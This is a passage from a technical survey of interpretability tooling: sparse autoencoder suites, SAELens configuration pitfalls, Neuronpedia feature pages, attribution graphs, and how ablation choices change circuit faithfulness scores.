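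### The main suites

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. There are over 2,000 SAEs including the versions with different sparsity, so a layer and a dictionary size are not enough to identify one.

Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, in December 2025. It covers all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every dictionary comes in base and chat versions. The suite adds transcoders for every layer, with and without skip connections, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. It also has a crosscoder for each model, which is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of four layers at once.

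Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with two sizes at each of four places in each of 32 layers. The dictionaries at one of the four places are transcoders. The largest suite for another family is *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which has 544 SAEs, two for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models.

| Suite | Where the dictionaries read | Features per dictionary | Activation rule | Training text |
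|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Attention, MLPs, residual stream; transcoders for 2B | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU | Google's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | The same, plus transcoders and cross-layer models | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU | Google's own; public prompts for chat versions |
| Llama Scope | Attention, MLPs, residual stream, transcoders | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK, then JumpReLU | SlimPajama, a public dataset |
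| Qwen-Scope | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK | Alibaba's own |

Llama Scope is the only release that outsiders could retrain on its original source of text. Gemma Scope 2 is the best choice for checking circuits made of features, because Qwen-Scope has no transcoders and Llama Scope covers a single model.

Individuals have started to release SAEs for newer models. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE for each of that model's 64 layers, but each was trained on only 110 million tokens of programming text, compared with 4 billion tokens for Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries. A feature that seems to be missing from the suite may have been rare in that text.

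### SAELens and the settings that must match

SAELens loads most of these suites by name. For instance, `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` with `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` selects one particular SAE. When the library trains a new SAE, it saves the settings in a file called `cfg.json`. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, users can look up the settings of any SAE trained with the library in this way. A mismatch in any of the following can make the dictionary fail without an error message:

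| Setting | Example | What can happen if it does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Hook name | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | The SAE receives activations from another layer or component |
| Normalisation | Rescale activations to a fixed average length | Too many or too few features become active |
| Context length | 128 tokens | Reconstruction gets worse later in the text |
| BOS handling | BOS token added, its activation left out of training | The first position has a very large error |
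| Model-loading options | `center_writing_weights: False` | The SAE receives activations from differently processed weights |

Layer numbers are easy to confuse. Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries read the residual stream entering a layer, while Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs read the stream leaving it. "Layer 8" in the first collection is therefore the output of layer 7. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, which shifts the numbering again. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, another collection for SAELens, avoids the ambiguity by specifying which entry of that list each dictionary uses.

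Releases also differ in how they handle normalisation. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled activations during training but then built the scaling factor into the SAE's weights, so users can pass in unscaled activations. The Qwen3.8 suite instead stores the factor alongside the weights, which suggests that users have to apply it themselves. If a JumpReLU dictionary receives activations ten times too small, few features will reach their thresholds. A TopK dictionary always keeps the same number of features, so the number of active features would not reveal the error.

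Gemma Scope and Llama Scope left BOS tokens out of training, and Qwen-Scope filtered out activations with extreme norms, which came mostly from the first token. These dictionaries didn't learn to reconstruct the excluded activations, so researchers should also leave those activations out when measuring reconstruction quality.

### Which GPT-2 dictionaries need processed weights

SAELens' *Usage Guide* says that most SAEs were trained on raw activations and warns that TransformerLens' default weight processing "may break your SAE". It recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`. For a residual-stream SAE, the only processing step that matters is centring, which removes the mean from everything added to the stream. A transcoder can also be affected when the loader folds the normalisation scale into the next layer, because its input is taken just after normalisation.

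Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries are probably an exception, because he trained them at TransformerLens hook points in early 2024, when the library still centred the weights by default. The documentation does not show whether he used that default. The model card of jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted* was empty in January 2025. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the public page for one of the dictionaries, lists the hook point, context length and dataset, but its main settings do not include weight processing.

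The safest way to tell whether an SAE was trained on centred activations is to try both centred and uncentred ones and see which it reconstructs better. If the entries of nearly every decoder direction sum to about zero, the SAE was probably trained on centred activations. The entries of a centred activation sum to zero, so a direction whose entries have a large sum would only add error. SAEs trained on centred activations need compatibility mode in TransformerLens 3.

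### The reconstruction test

The basic test for all these mismatches is to compare the SAE's error with the error from always predicting the average activation:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than the average. In SAELens, with the activations of a few thousand tokens of ordinary text in `cache`, the test takes a few lines:

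```python
x = cache[sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name][:, 1:]  # leave out BOS
x_hat = sae(x)
error = (x - x_hat).pow(2).sum(-1).mean()
baseline = (x - x.mean((0, 1))).pow(2).sum(-1).mean()
print(error / baseline)
print((sae.encode(x) > 0).sum(-1).float().mean())  # L0
```

A result near or above 1 almost certainly means a mismatch. Lower results are better judged against the published score than against a fixed cut-off. Using the wrong layer may raise the error only moderately, because each layer adds little to the residual stream. It therefore helps to run the test on neighbouring layers too, since the right one should give the lowest error.

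Published scores do not all use the same formula. He et al. divide the error by the average squared length of *x*, without subtracting the mean. Suppose the mean activation vector has a squared length of 900, the variance around it is 100, and the SAE's error is 50 (invented numbers). The formula above gives 50% of the variance explained, while theirs gives 95%.

Reconstruction can also look good when something is wrong. Shortly after Bloom published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, another researcher evaluated the dictionaries with different code. GPT-2's normal loss is about 3.3.

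| Score | Layer 1, published | Layer 1, second researcher | Layer 7, published | Layer 7, second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 98% | 95% | 93% | 86% |
| Average active features | 14.7 | 15 | 57 | 59 |
| Model's loss when it uses the reconstruction | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

A second researcher initially failed to reproduce Bloom's results for a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The wrong hook point, padding and a different dataset were all considered before the cause was found. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, and the second researcher had used longer ones. With texts of 128 tokens, the second researcher got Bloom's results. At layer 1, the explained variance and the number of active features had looked fine, and only the loss had shown a serious problem, so a good check also includes the loss.

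Some reports convert the loss into a score between 0% (the loss when the activation is ablated) and 100% (the original model's loss). *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* warns that this score makes residual-stream SAEs look better than they are, because ablating the whole stream raises the loss so much. If ablation raised the loss from 3.3 to 10.3, an SAE that raised it to 4.0 would still score 90%.

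### Limits of the dictionaries

A circuit made of features leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Llama-3.1-8B uses the reconstruction from a 128,000-feature dictionary at layer 15, its loss rises by 0.162, equivalent to a drop of about 15% in the typical probability of the correct next token. Adding an error term restores the model's behaviour, but part of the computation then runs through an unexplained term. This is acceptable for testing whether one feature has an effect, but it is a bigger problem for claiming that a set of features explains the whole behaviour.

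A feature can also be inactive on text that fits its description. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with L that may stay off on "lion" because a more specific lion feature is active instead, which researchers call absorption. Looking only at the texts where a feature is most active would not reveal absorption, so a check should also include examples chosen by their meaning. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, which encourages general features to stay general by making smaller portions of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own. They still list the related problem of broad features splitting into narrow ones as open.

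It is also unclear how useful SAEs are compared with simpler methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would put less work into basic SAE research, after simple linear probes had detected harmful prompts better than SAE-based ones. Nine months later it released Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs, but still interested in large circuits and in debugging strange model behaviour. They list comparison with simple baselines as an open problem. The two positions are compatible because an SAE can suggest what to investigate even if it isn't the best detector. Gemma Scope 2 is useful for checking a published feature either way, although a simple probe that works as well would weaken the case that the feature is special.

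### Findings that others have checked

An earlier study had found that SAEs trained on a base model usually work on its chat version. He et al. tested this by running the Llama Scope SAEs on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, using about 4,000 conversations. Except at the last layer, they found no significant deterioration in the loss or the number of active features. With the layer-15 dictionary described above, the loss rose by only 0.090, though they note that the conversations may have been easier to predict despite errors. An average loss could also hide a few missing features that matter only in chat, such as ones involved in refusals. Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries reduce this risk because they are base dictionaries trained further on the chat model's answers.

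Another team used Gemma Scope to match features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, with positive results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they argue that the matches probably depend on the shared seed. Outsiders could not test this with Gemma Scope alone. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity at selected layers, so users can now check whether a feature there reappears when training starts from a different seed.

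McDougall and colleagues checked Anthropic's finding that cross-layer transcoders give simpler attribution graphs than single-layer ones. They found the same on Gemma 3, where cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence on the output. Skip connections reduced the number further. Anthropic's original models are not public, so this tested whether the finding generalises to another model. The published comparison shows only one prompt, an unfinished abbreviation of "National Data Authority".

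## Neuronpedia pages and attribution graphs as public evidence

Anyone who downloads a dictionary can work out when its features are active, but Neuronpedia has already done this for tens of millions of features and gives each one a web page. A paper can link to that page as evidence of what the feature represents. The site also hosts attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced each other and the model's output on a single prompt.

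### What a feature page holds

A typical page has five parts:

- Passages from a fixed text sample on which the feature was most active.
- A histogram of the feature's activations, and its density, the share of tokens on which it is active.
- The tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. These come from multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding, which leaves out any effect through later layers.
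- A short explanation from a language model.
- Controls for testing the feature on new text, and for steering, which means raising or lowering its activation while the model runs.

A Neuronpedia explanation can rest on very little evidence. For feature 2028 at layer 5 of a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the single word "to" as the explanation. The text sample has about 2.1 million tokens and the feature's density is 0.001%, so it was probably active on only about 20 of them. "To" makes up more than 1% of ordinary English, so the sample may contain 20,000 instances of it. Even if every activation was on "to", the explanation would be nearly useless for predicting which instances activate the feature. The tokens the feature promotes don't help, since they include " one", a Ukrainian word for "original" and the French "blanches" (white). Ameisen, Lindsey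 and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that promoted tokens are usually more informative in later layers.

Neuronpedia lists another feature with a density of 0.000% and no examples. Such a feature may still be active on other text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 5% of the features in a large dictionary were never active on one text sample, compared with 1% on a sample closer to the training text.

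The technical settings on a page also need checking. For one dictionary at layer 2, Neuronpedia lists the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". A reader who trusted the second entry would apply the wrong activation function. The page for feature 2028 lists no configuration.

### Testing a claim about Texas

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, present an open library for computing attribution graphs. In one example, Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found six features at "Dallas" that they labelled "Texas". The link to their graph lists one as `20_15589_9`, which means layer 20, feature 15589, position 9. A reader could test the label in four steps:

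1. Open the feature from the graph instead of looking up its number in a dictionary. Hanna and colleagues write that they used a transcoder with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 per layer. But the 21 features in the linked graph all have numbers below 16,384, so the graph almost certainly uses a smaller dictionary. Feature 15589 in the larger one would be unrelated.
2. Write some sentences that should activate the feature, for instance about Houston, and some that should not, about Oklahoma or a man called Dallas. Then run them in the test field.
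3. Read examples with weak activations as well as the strongest ones.
4. Suppress the feature on the original prompt and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely. Do the same with an unrelated feature that is about as active, since a large enough change to any feature can disrupt the answer.

If suppressing one feature in a group of six does nothing, the other five may be making up for it. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed a whole "Texas" group on Neuronpedia, and the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" group instead produced "Texas". These results are more informative than a garbled answer because each intervention removed one step and left the other working. Lin calls them strong evidence but not proof.

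Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features to ten times their value on a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. They describe the Texas features as ablated, but multiplying by −4 is a much stronger intervention than setting them to zero. The published probabilities are for a prompt worded differently from the graph's, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In this prompt "Dallas" is at position 6, so a reader who copied position 9 from the graph would change the features at "capital" instead.

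### How well explanations predict activations

Neuronpedia's automatic explanations build on a method that OpenAI published in 2023. A language model reads passages along with a feature's activation on each token, then writes a description of the feature. To score the description, a second model uses it to predict where the feature is active in other passages. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* describes a variant that, since May 2025, has also shown the first model the tokens that the feature promotes.

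A description can score well just by being broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high score because it covers every place where the feature is active, although it also covers many where it isn't.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features stay off on text that should activate them. For each of 2,061 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature and had it write ten similar ones. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with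 83% for real examples, so the quality of the new passages probably doesn't explain the failures. This 6% failure rate is fairly low, but the rate across the whole dictionary may be higher because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of their initial sample, including rare features and features that needed longer context.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even an accurate explanation may not identify a feature, because many features can share it. The paper also cites earlier evidence that a high explanation score does not necessarily predict what happens when someone intervenes on the feature.

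Neuronpedia pages are also limited by their fixed text sample, which normally comes from one dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that many neurons showed a clear pattern on each dataset, but that the pattern changed from one dataset to another. On one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested a connection with song titles. When the researchers used 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. They recommended using several datasets.

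*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) is more encouraging, though it concerns SAEs for models that turn medical texts into vectors for search. For all three models, explanations based on one dataset helped predict activations on all five others. The test was fairly easy because each feature was either among the 20 strongest on a text or inactive. Simple lists of characteristic words did almost as well as explanations from a language model.

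*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test. It takes examples from every quartile of a feature's activations and tests explanations on different articles from those used to write them. Some negative examples are texts on which a similar feature is active. These would probably show that a description like "stop" is too broad.

A low score does not show whether the problem is with the feature or the explanation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations from three language models on three measures. A researcher then sorts the features into categories such as "noisy activation", which means that the feature has no coherent pattern, and "missed context", which means that the explanation left out something like the topic. *DECODE* treats agreement between the models as a sign of reliability but acknowledges that the models may share biases.

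People can also misread a feature's examples. Ameisen and colleagues had concluded from ordinary text examples that one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they checked their labels for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a GPT-2 feature whose top examples suggest that it detects later years. But its direct effect on the output is to promote numbers above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it can promote 62 after 90. Examples show when a feature is active, but researchers need separate evidence for claims about what it does.

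### How an attribution graph is computed

Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs at Anthropic, and circuit-tracer computes them for open models:

1. Run the model on a prompt and replace each MLP's output with the transcoders' prediction plus an error term, which is whatever the prediction missed.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values from this run, which makes direct effects between features linear.
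3. Compute these effects for every pair of features, and for the input tokens, error terms and likeliest output tokens.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output.

For a single-layer transcoder, the edge from source feature *s* to target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, d_s^\top J \, e_t$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activation, *d<sub>s</sub>* is the direction it writes, *e<sub>t</sub>* is the direction the target reads, and *J* describes how the frozen model connects the two places. For a cross-layer transcoder, the formula adds up the effects from every layer the source writes to.

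The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation rule. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, −0.5 from another feature and 1.5 from an error term (invented numbers). Its input is 4. For pruning, the method ignores the signs and converts the edges to shares, here 60%, 10% and 30%. If *M* is the matrix of all these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

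$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that together account for a chosen share of the influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of pruning on the graph for one acronym prompt. Completeness measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features and tokens rather than errors, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
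|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The link to the Dallas graph sets this threshold to 0.6, so someone who recomputes the graph with the default will see more nodes.

The error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace a path back beyond them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Because the error terms guarantee that the output matches the original model's, this match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without error terms, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

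Freezing attention hides what determines where the model attends. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because the name followed "Aunt". An attribution graph for an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt would also miss much of the published explanation, which depends on what the heads attend to.

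A graph is therefore a hypothesis to test by intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over more layers. In their case studies, they usually tried intervening at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a hypothesis.

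Some of the features in these graphs are single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined up to 200 graphs for each of nine open transcoders. Neurons made up at most 33% of the features in early layers, but 63% in the middle layers for one Qwen3 14B transcoder. Single-neuron features are easier to check because a neuron is part of the model and has the same index for everyone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no dictionaries and finds that about 100 MLP neurons are enough for a circuit on a standard subject-verb agreement test. Ameisen and colleagues, using their own measures, had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders.

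### Repeating the results on open models

Anthropic's main findings were about Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* that their work on open models had reproduced many of the original findings.

| Finding or method | Tested on | Result |
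|---|---|---|
| The model recalls "Texas" on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin" | Gemma 2 2B | Found, along with shortcuts straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" |
| Neurons in GPT-2 small favour years later than the starting year | The same model, with cross-layer transcoders | Related features found, but the mechanism looks somewhat different |
| Models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry | Attribution graphs for addition | Not recovered; the graphs show lookup tables instead |
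| Attribution graphs that also explain attention | No open model by August 2025 | Not yet reproduced |

Hanna and colleagues also repeated a finding about language using Gemma 2 2B. When they set the "Spanish" features to −2 times their value, the model used English to continue a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. A later section covers the attempt to repeat Anthropic's rhyme-planning result.

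The tests on Gemma were generalisation tests, and they were not fully independent because two of Anthropic's lead researchers helped write circuit-tracer. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire wrote its own code and trained its own transcoder, so a bug in circuit-tracer is unlikely to explain all the agreement.

Goodfire's study is the most useful comparison because others had already analysed the same behaviour in the same model. Goodfire chose features using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then tested them on about 100 starting years. One feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted answers from about 10 to 30. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. The earlier study had averaged over many prompts and found neurons that adjusted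 to the starting year. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably come from how sparse transcoders represent a computation. A graph for one prompt can show how the model got from 11 to a later year without showing a general rule.

The group's technical results were mixed too. Cross-layer transcoders outperformed single-layer ones on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Skip connections, which simplified graphs in Gemma Scope 2, gave no clear advantage on GPT-2 and a small one on Llama. In many graphs, error nodes still blocked the important paths. A circuit-tracing release from Fudan University, now hosted on Neuronpedia, includes attention and begins to fill the gap there.

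### Who runs the site and what a link is worth

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) says that Decode Research builds and operates the site and that there are no plans to make money from it. The site's supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic, whose methods it hosts. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* includes an early budget of $250,000 for one year.

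Much of the evidence on Neuronpedia would remain available if the site lost its funding. The code is public, and anyone can run a copy of the site (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). The first data export contained over 4 terabytes, including more than 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Researchers can also recompute a feature's examples from the dictionary.

A more likely problem is that the page changes while the link still works. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced seven rounds of updates between January and October 2026. Users can also generate new explanations with a different model. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, used the site's default explanations from GPT-4o-mini and newer ones from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a paper quotes an explanation without giving its date and the model that wrote it, the quotation may not match what readers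 find later.

Neuronpedia's suggested citation lists Lin's name, the year 2023 and the home page, which is fair credit but does not identify any feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also cites version 1 of the data export, so readers have a fixed version to check against.

Links to attribution graphs contain more detail, including the selected features, their labels and the pruning threshold. But the Dallas link does not name the dictionary, so readers have to infer it from the feature numbers. Circuit-tracer can save the whole graph as a file for authors to publish. Authors should also say where they got the library, because the PyPI package that `pip install circuit-tracer` downloads comes from another developer's copy of the code, even though its suggested citation points to Decode Research's repository.

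## Faithfulness scores and the choices inside them

Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit is a faithfulness score. In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-scored the same circuit and got results above 100% and below 0% just by changing details of the test that most papers treat as minor.

### The formula

For IOI, the usual score is the logit difference recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\Delta_{\text{circuit}}(x)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\Delta_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

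Δ(*x*) is the logit difference on prompt *x*, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts. Δ<sub>model</sub> comes from the full model, and Δ<sub>circuit</sub> from the model after the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. At 100%, the circuit's average logit difference in favor of the right name equals the full model's. Above 100% it is larger, and below zero the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit on average.

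Here is the calculation for three prompts (invented numbers):

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.17 | 2.83 | 152% |

The formula divides the two averages and gives 89%. Averaging the three percentages instead gives 152%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores for the IOI circuit when they averaged the percentages. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model scores the two names almost equally. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

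### Six choices

To compute the circuit's logit difference, a researcher has to decide what to ablate and how. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or SAE features |
| Component type | Nodes (a unit's whole output), edges (the connection from one unit to another), or paths (chains of edges from input to output) |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, noise, or the activation from another prompt (resample ablation) |
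| Token positions | Treat a head as one unit, or as a separate unit at each position |
| Direction | Damage a run on the clean prompt, or repair a run on the corrupted one |
| Set | Intervene on the circuit, or on its complement (everything else) |

The last two choices combine into four tests. Ablating the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and ablating the complement should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring the complement should not. Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both measure how closely the circuit matches the full model, but they can give different results because, when the circuit is restored, the clean signal can also travel through connections outside it.

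Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had tested their results in the same way:

| Study | Units | Component type | Replacement from | Positions | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Restore circuit |
| Factual recall (2022) | Layers | Nodes | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore circuit |
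| IOI (2022) | Heads | Nodes | Mean | Specific | Ablate complement |
| Automated search, ACDC (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate complement |
| Docstrings (2023) | Heads | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Restore circuit |
| Greater-than (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate complement |
| Sports facts (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Ablate complement |

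This summary is not certain, because the same paper's appendix describes the docstring test as ablating the complement rather than restoring the circuit.

### Re-scoring three circuits

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the faithfulness scores rose substantially. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at specific token positions, which matches the original hypothesis best. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.

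The docstring circuit belongs to a four-layer model that completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next argument. The circuit's score is the share of prompts for which the correct name ranks first. In edge-level tests, mean ablation gave a significantly better score than resample ablation. Distinguishing token positions lowered the docstring scores but raised the IOI scores, so no simple correction can convert one kind of score into another.

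For sports facts, Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Babe Ruth plays the sport of", and the score is how often the model ranks the right sport above the other two. Mean-ablating the entire model gives about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample-ablating it gives 0%, because the replacement always comes from a player of a different sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues do not count this against the original study, because its researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a full circuit.

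### Why the ablation changes the score

Ablating a node, such as a head, disturbs every path through it, because every later component can read its output. Ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives. If a circuit includes two heads but not the connection between them, a node-level test leaves that connection working, while an edge-level test removes it.

In an invented example, head A feeds head B, and B and a third head C write to the logits. The circuit includes all three heads but omits the connection from A to C. In the full model, B adds 4 to the logit difference and C subtracts 1 because of what it receives from A, so the total is 3. A node-level test keeps all three heads and gives 100%. An edge-level test cuts the connection from A to C, and if C then contributes nothing, the score is 133%. The IOI circuit contains negative name movers, so something similar may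 explain its high edge-level scores, but Miller and colleagues do not trace the cause.

A faithfulness score depends partly on the value that replaces an ablated activation. Mean ablation removes what varies between prompts but keeps what is constant across them, such as a signal that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes both. Resample ablation keeps the constant part but brings in names from another prompt, which can cause errors in later heads.

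Miller and colleagues showed the consequence in a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a model's weights. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit can omit this edge under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy, but must include it under zero ablation, which destroys the information. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit to test three search algorithms based on resample ablation, and none fully recovered it. Edge-based versions of all three had perfect scores when tested against the resample-ablation circuit.

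They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. Their only firm rules are that edge-level circuits need edge-level tests and that circuits with token positions need tests that distinguish those positions.

### Can one method be best practice?

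Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, were more willing to recommend particular settings. They favour corrupting a prompt by swapping a key word for a similar one, and oppose adding random noise to the word's embedding (a method covered in a later section). On clean IOI prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. After a swap, their attention followed the same pattern with the two names reversed, but after noise they split it almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

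They also prefer logit differences to probabilities. After the swap, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head that works against this answer can lower the probability by at most 0.03. They therefore missed negative name mover 11.10 when they measured probabilities, but found it when they measured logit differences.

These are good reasons to avoid noise and probabilities, but they don't settle other choices, such as which names to change. Swapping the repeated name missed most of the name movers, while changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several corruptions.

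Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue for a single method. They replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big)$$

Here *M* is the original model, *M<sub>a</sub>* is the same model with the component fixed at *a*, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far the predictions move from the original ones. They argue that an ablation can do harm by deleting information or by inserting misleading information, and that only the deletion reflects the component's importance. A replacement that carries no information about the prompt must be either a constant or a random draw. The average loss over random draws can't be lower than the loss with the best constant, so optimal ablation, which uses that constant, does the least damage of any such method. For the median component of GPT-2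 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation.

This argument is strong if the question is how well the model could do without a component. But the best constant can still signal that a name comes next, so optimal ablation, like mean ablation, doesn't test how the model decides to predict a name.

### Testing several settings

Miller and colleagues released *AutoCircuit*, an open library for re-scoring circuits quickly. It works with TransformerLens models and supports zero, mean and resample ablation. Users write each edge as text, so `A2.4->Resid End` is the connection from head 2.4 to the final residual stream. ACDC, which tries removing each edge in turn, ran much faster in AutoCircuit than in its official code on a two-layer test model.

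Some later papers test more than one ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits with activations from corrupted prompts and also with mean ablation. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The next section covers a 2026 study that varied seven choices at once.

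### Models with known circuits

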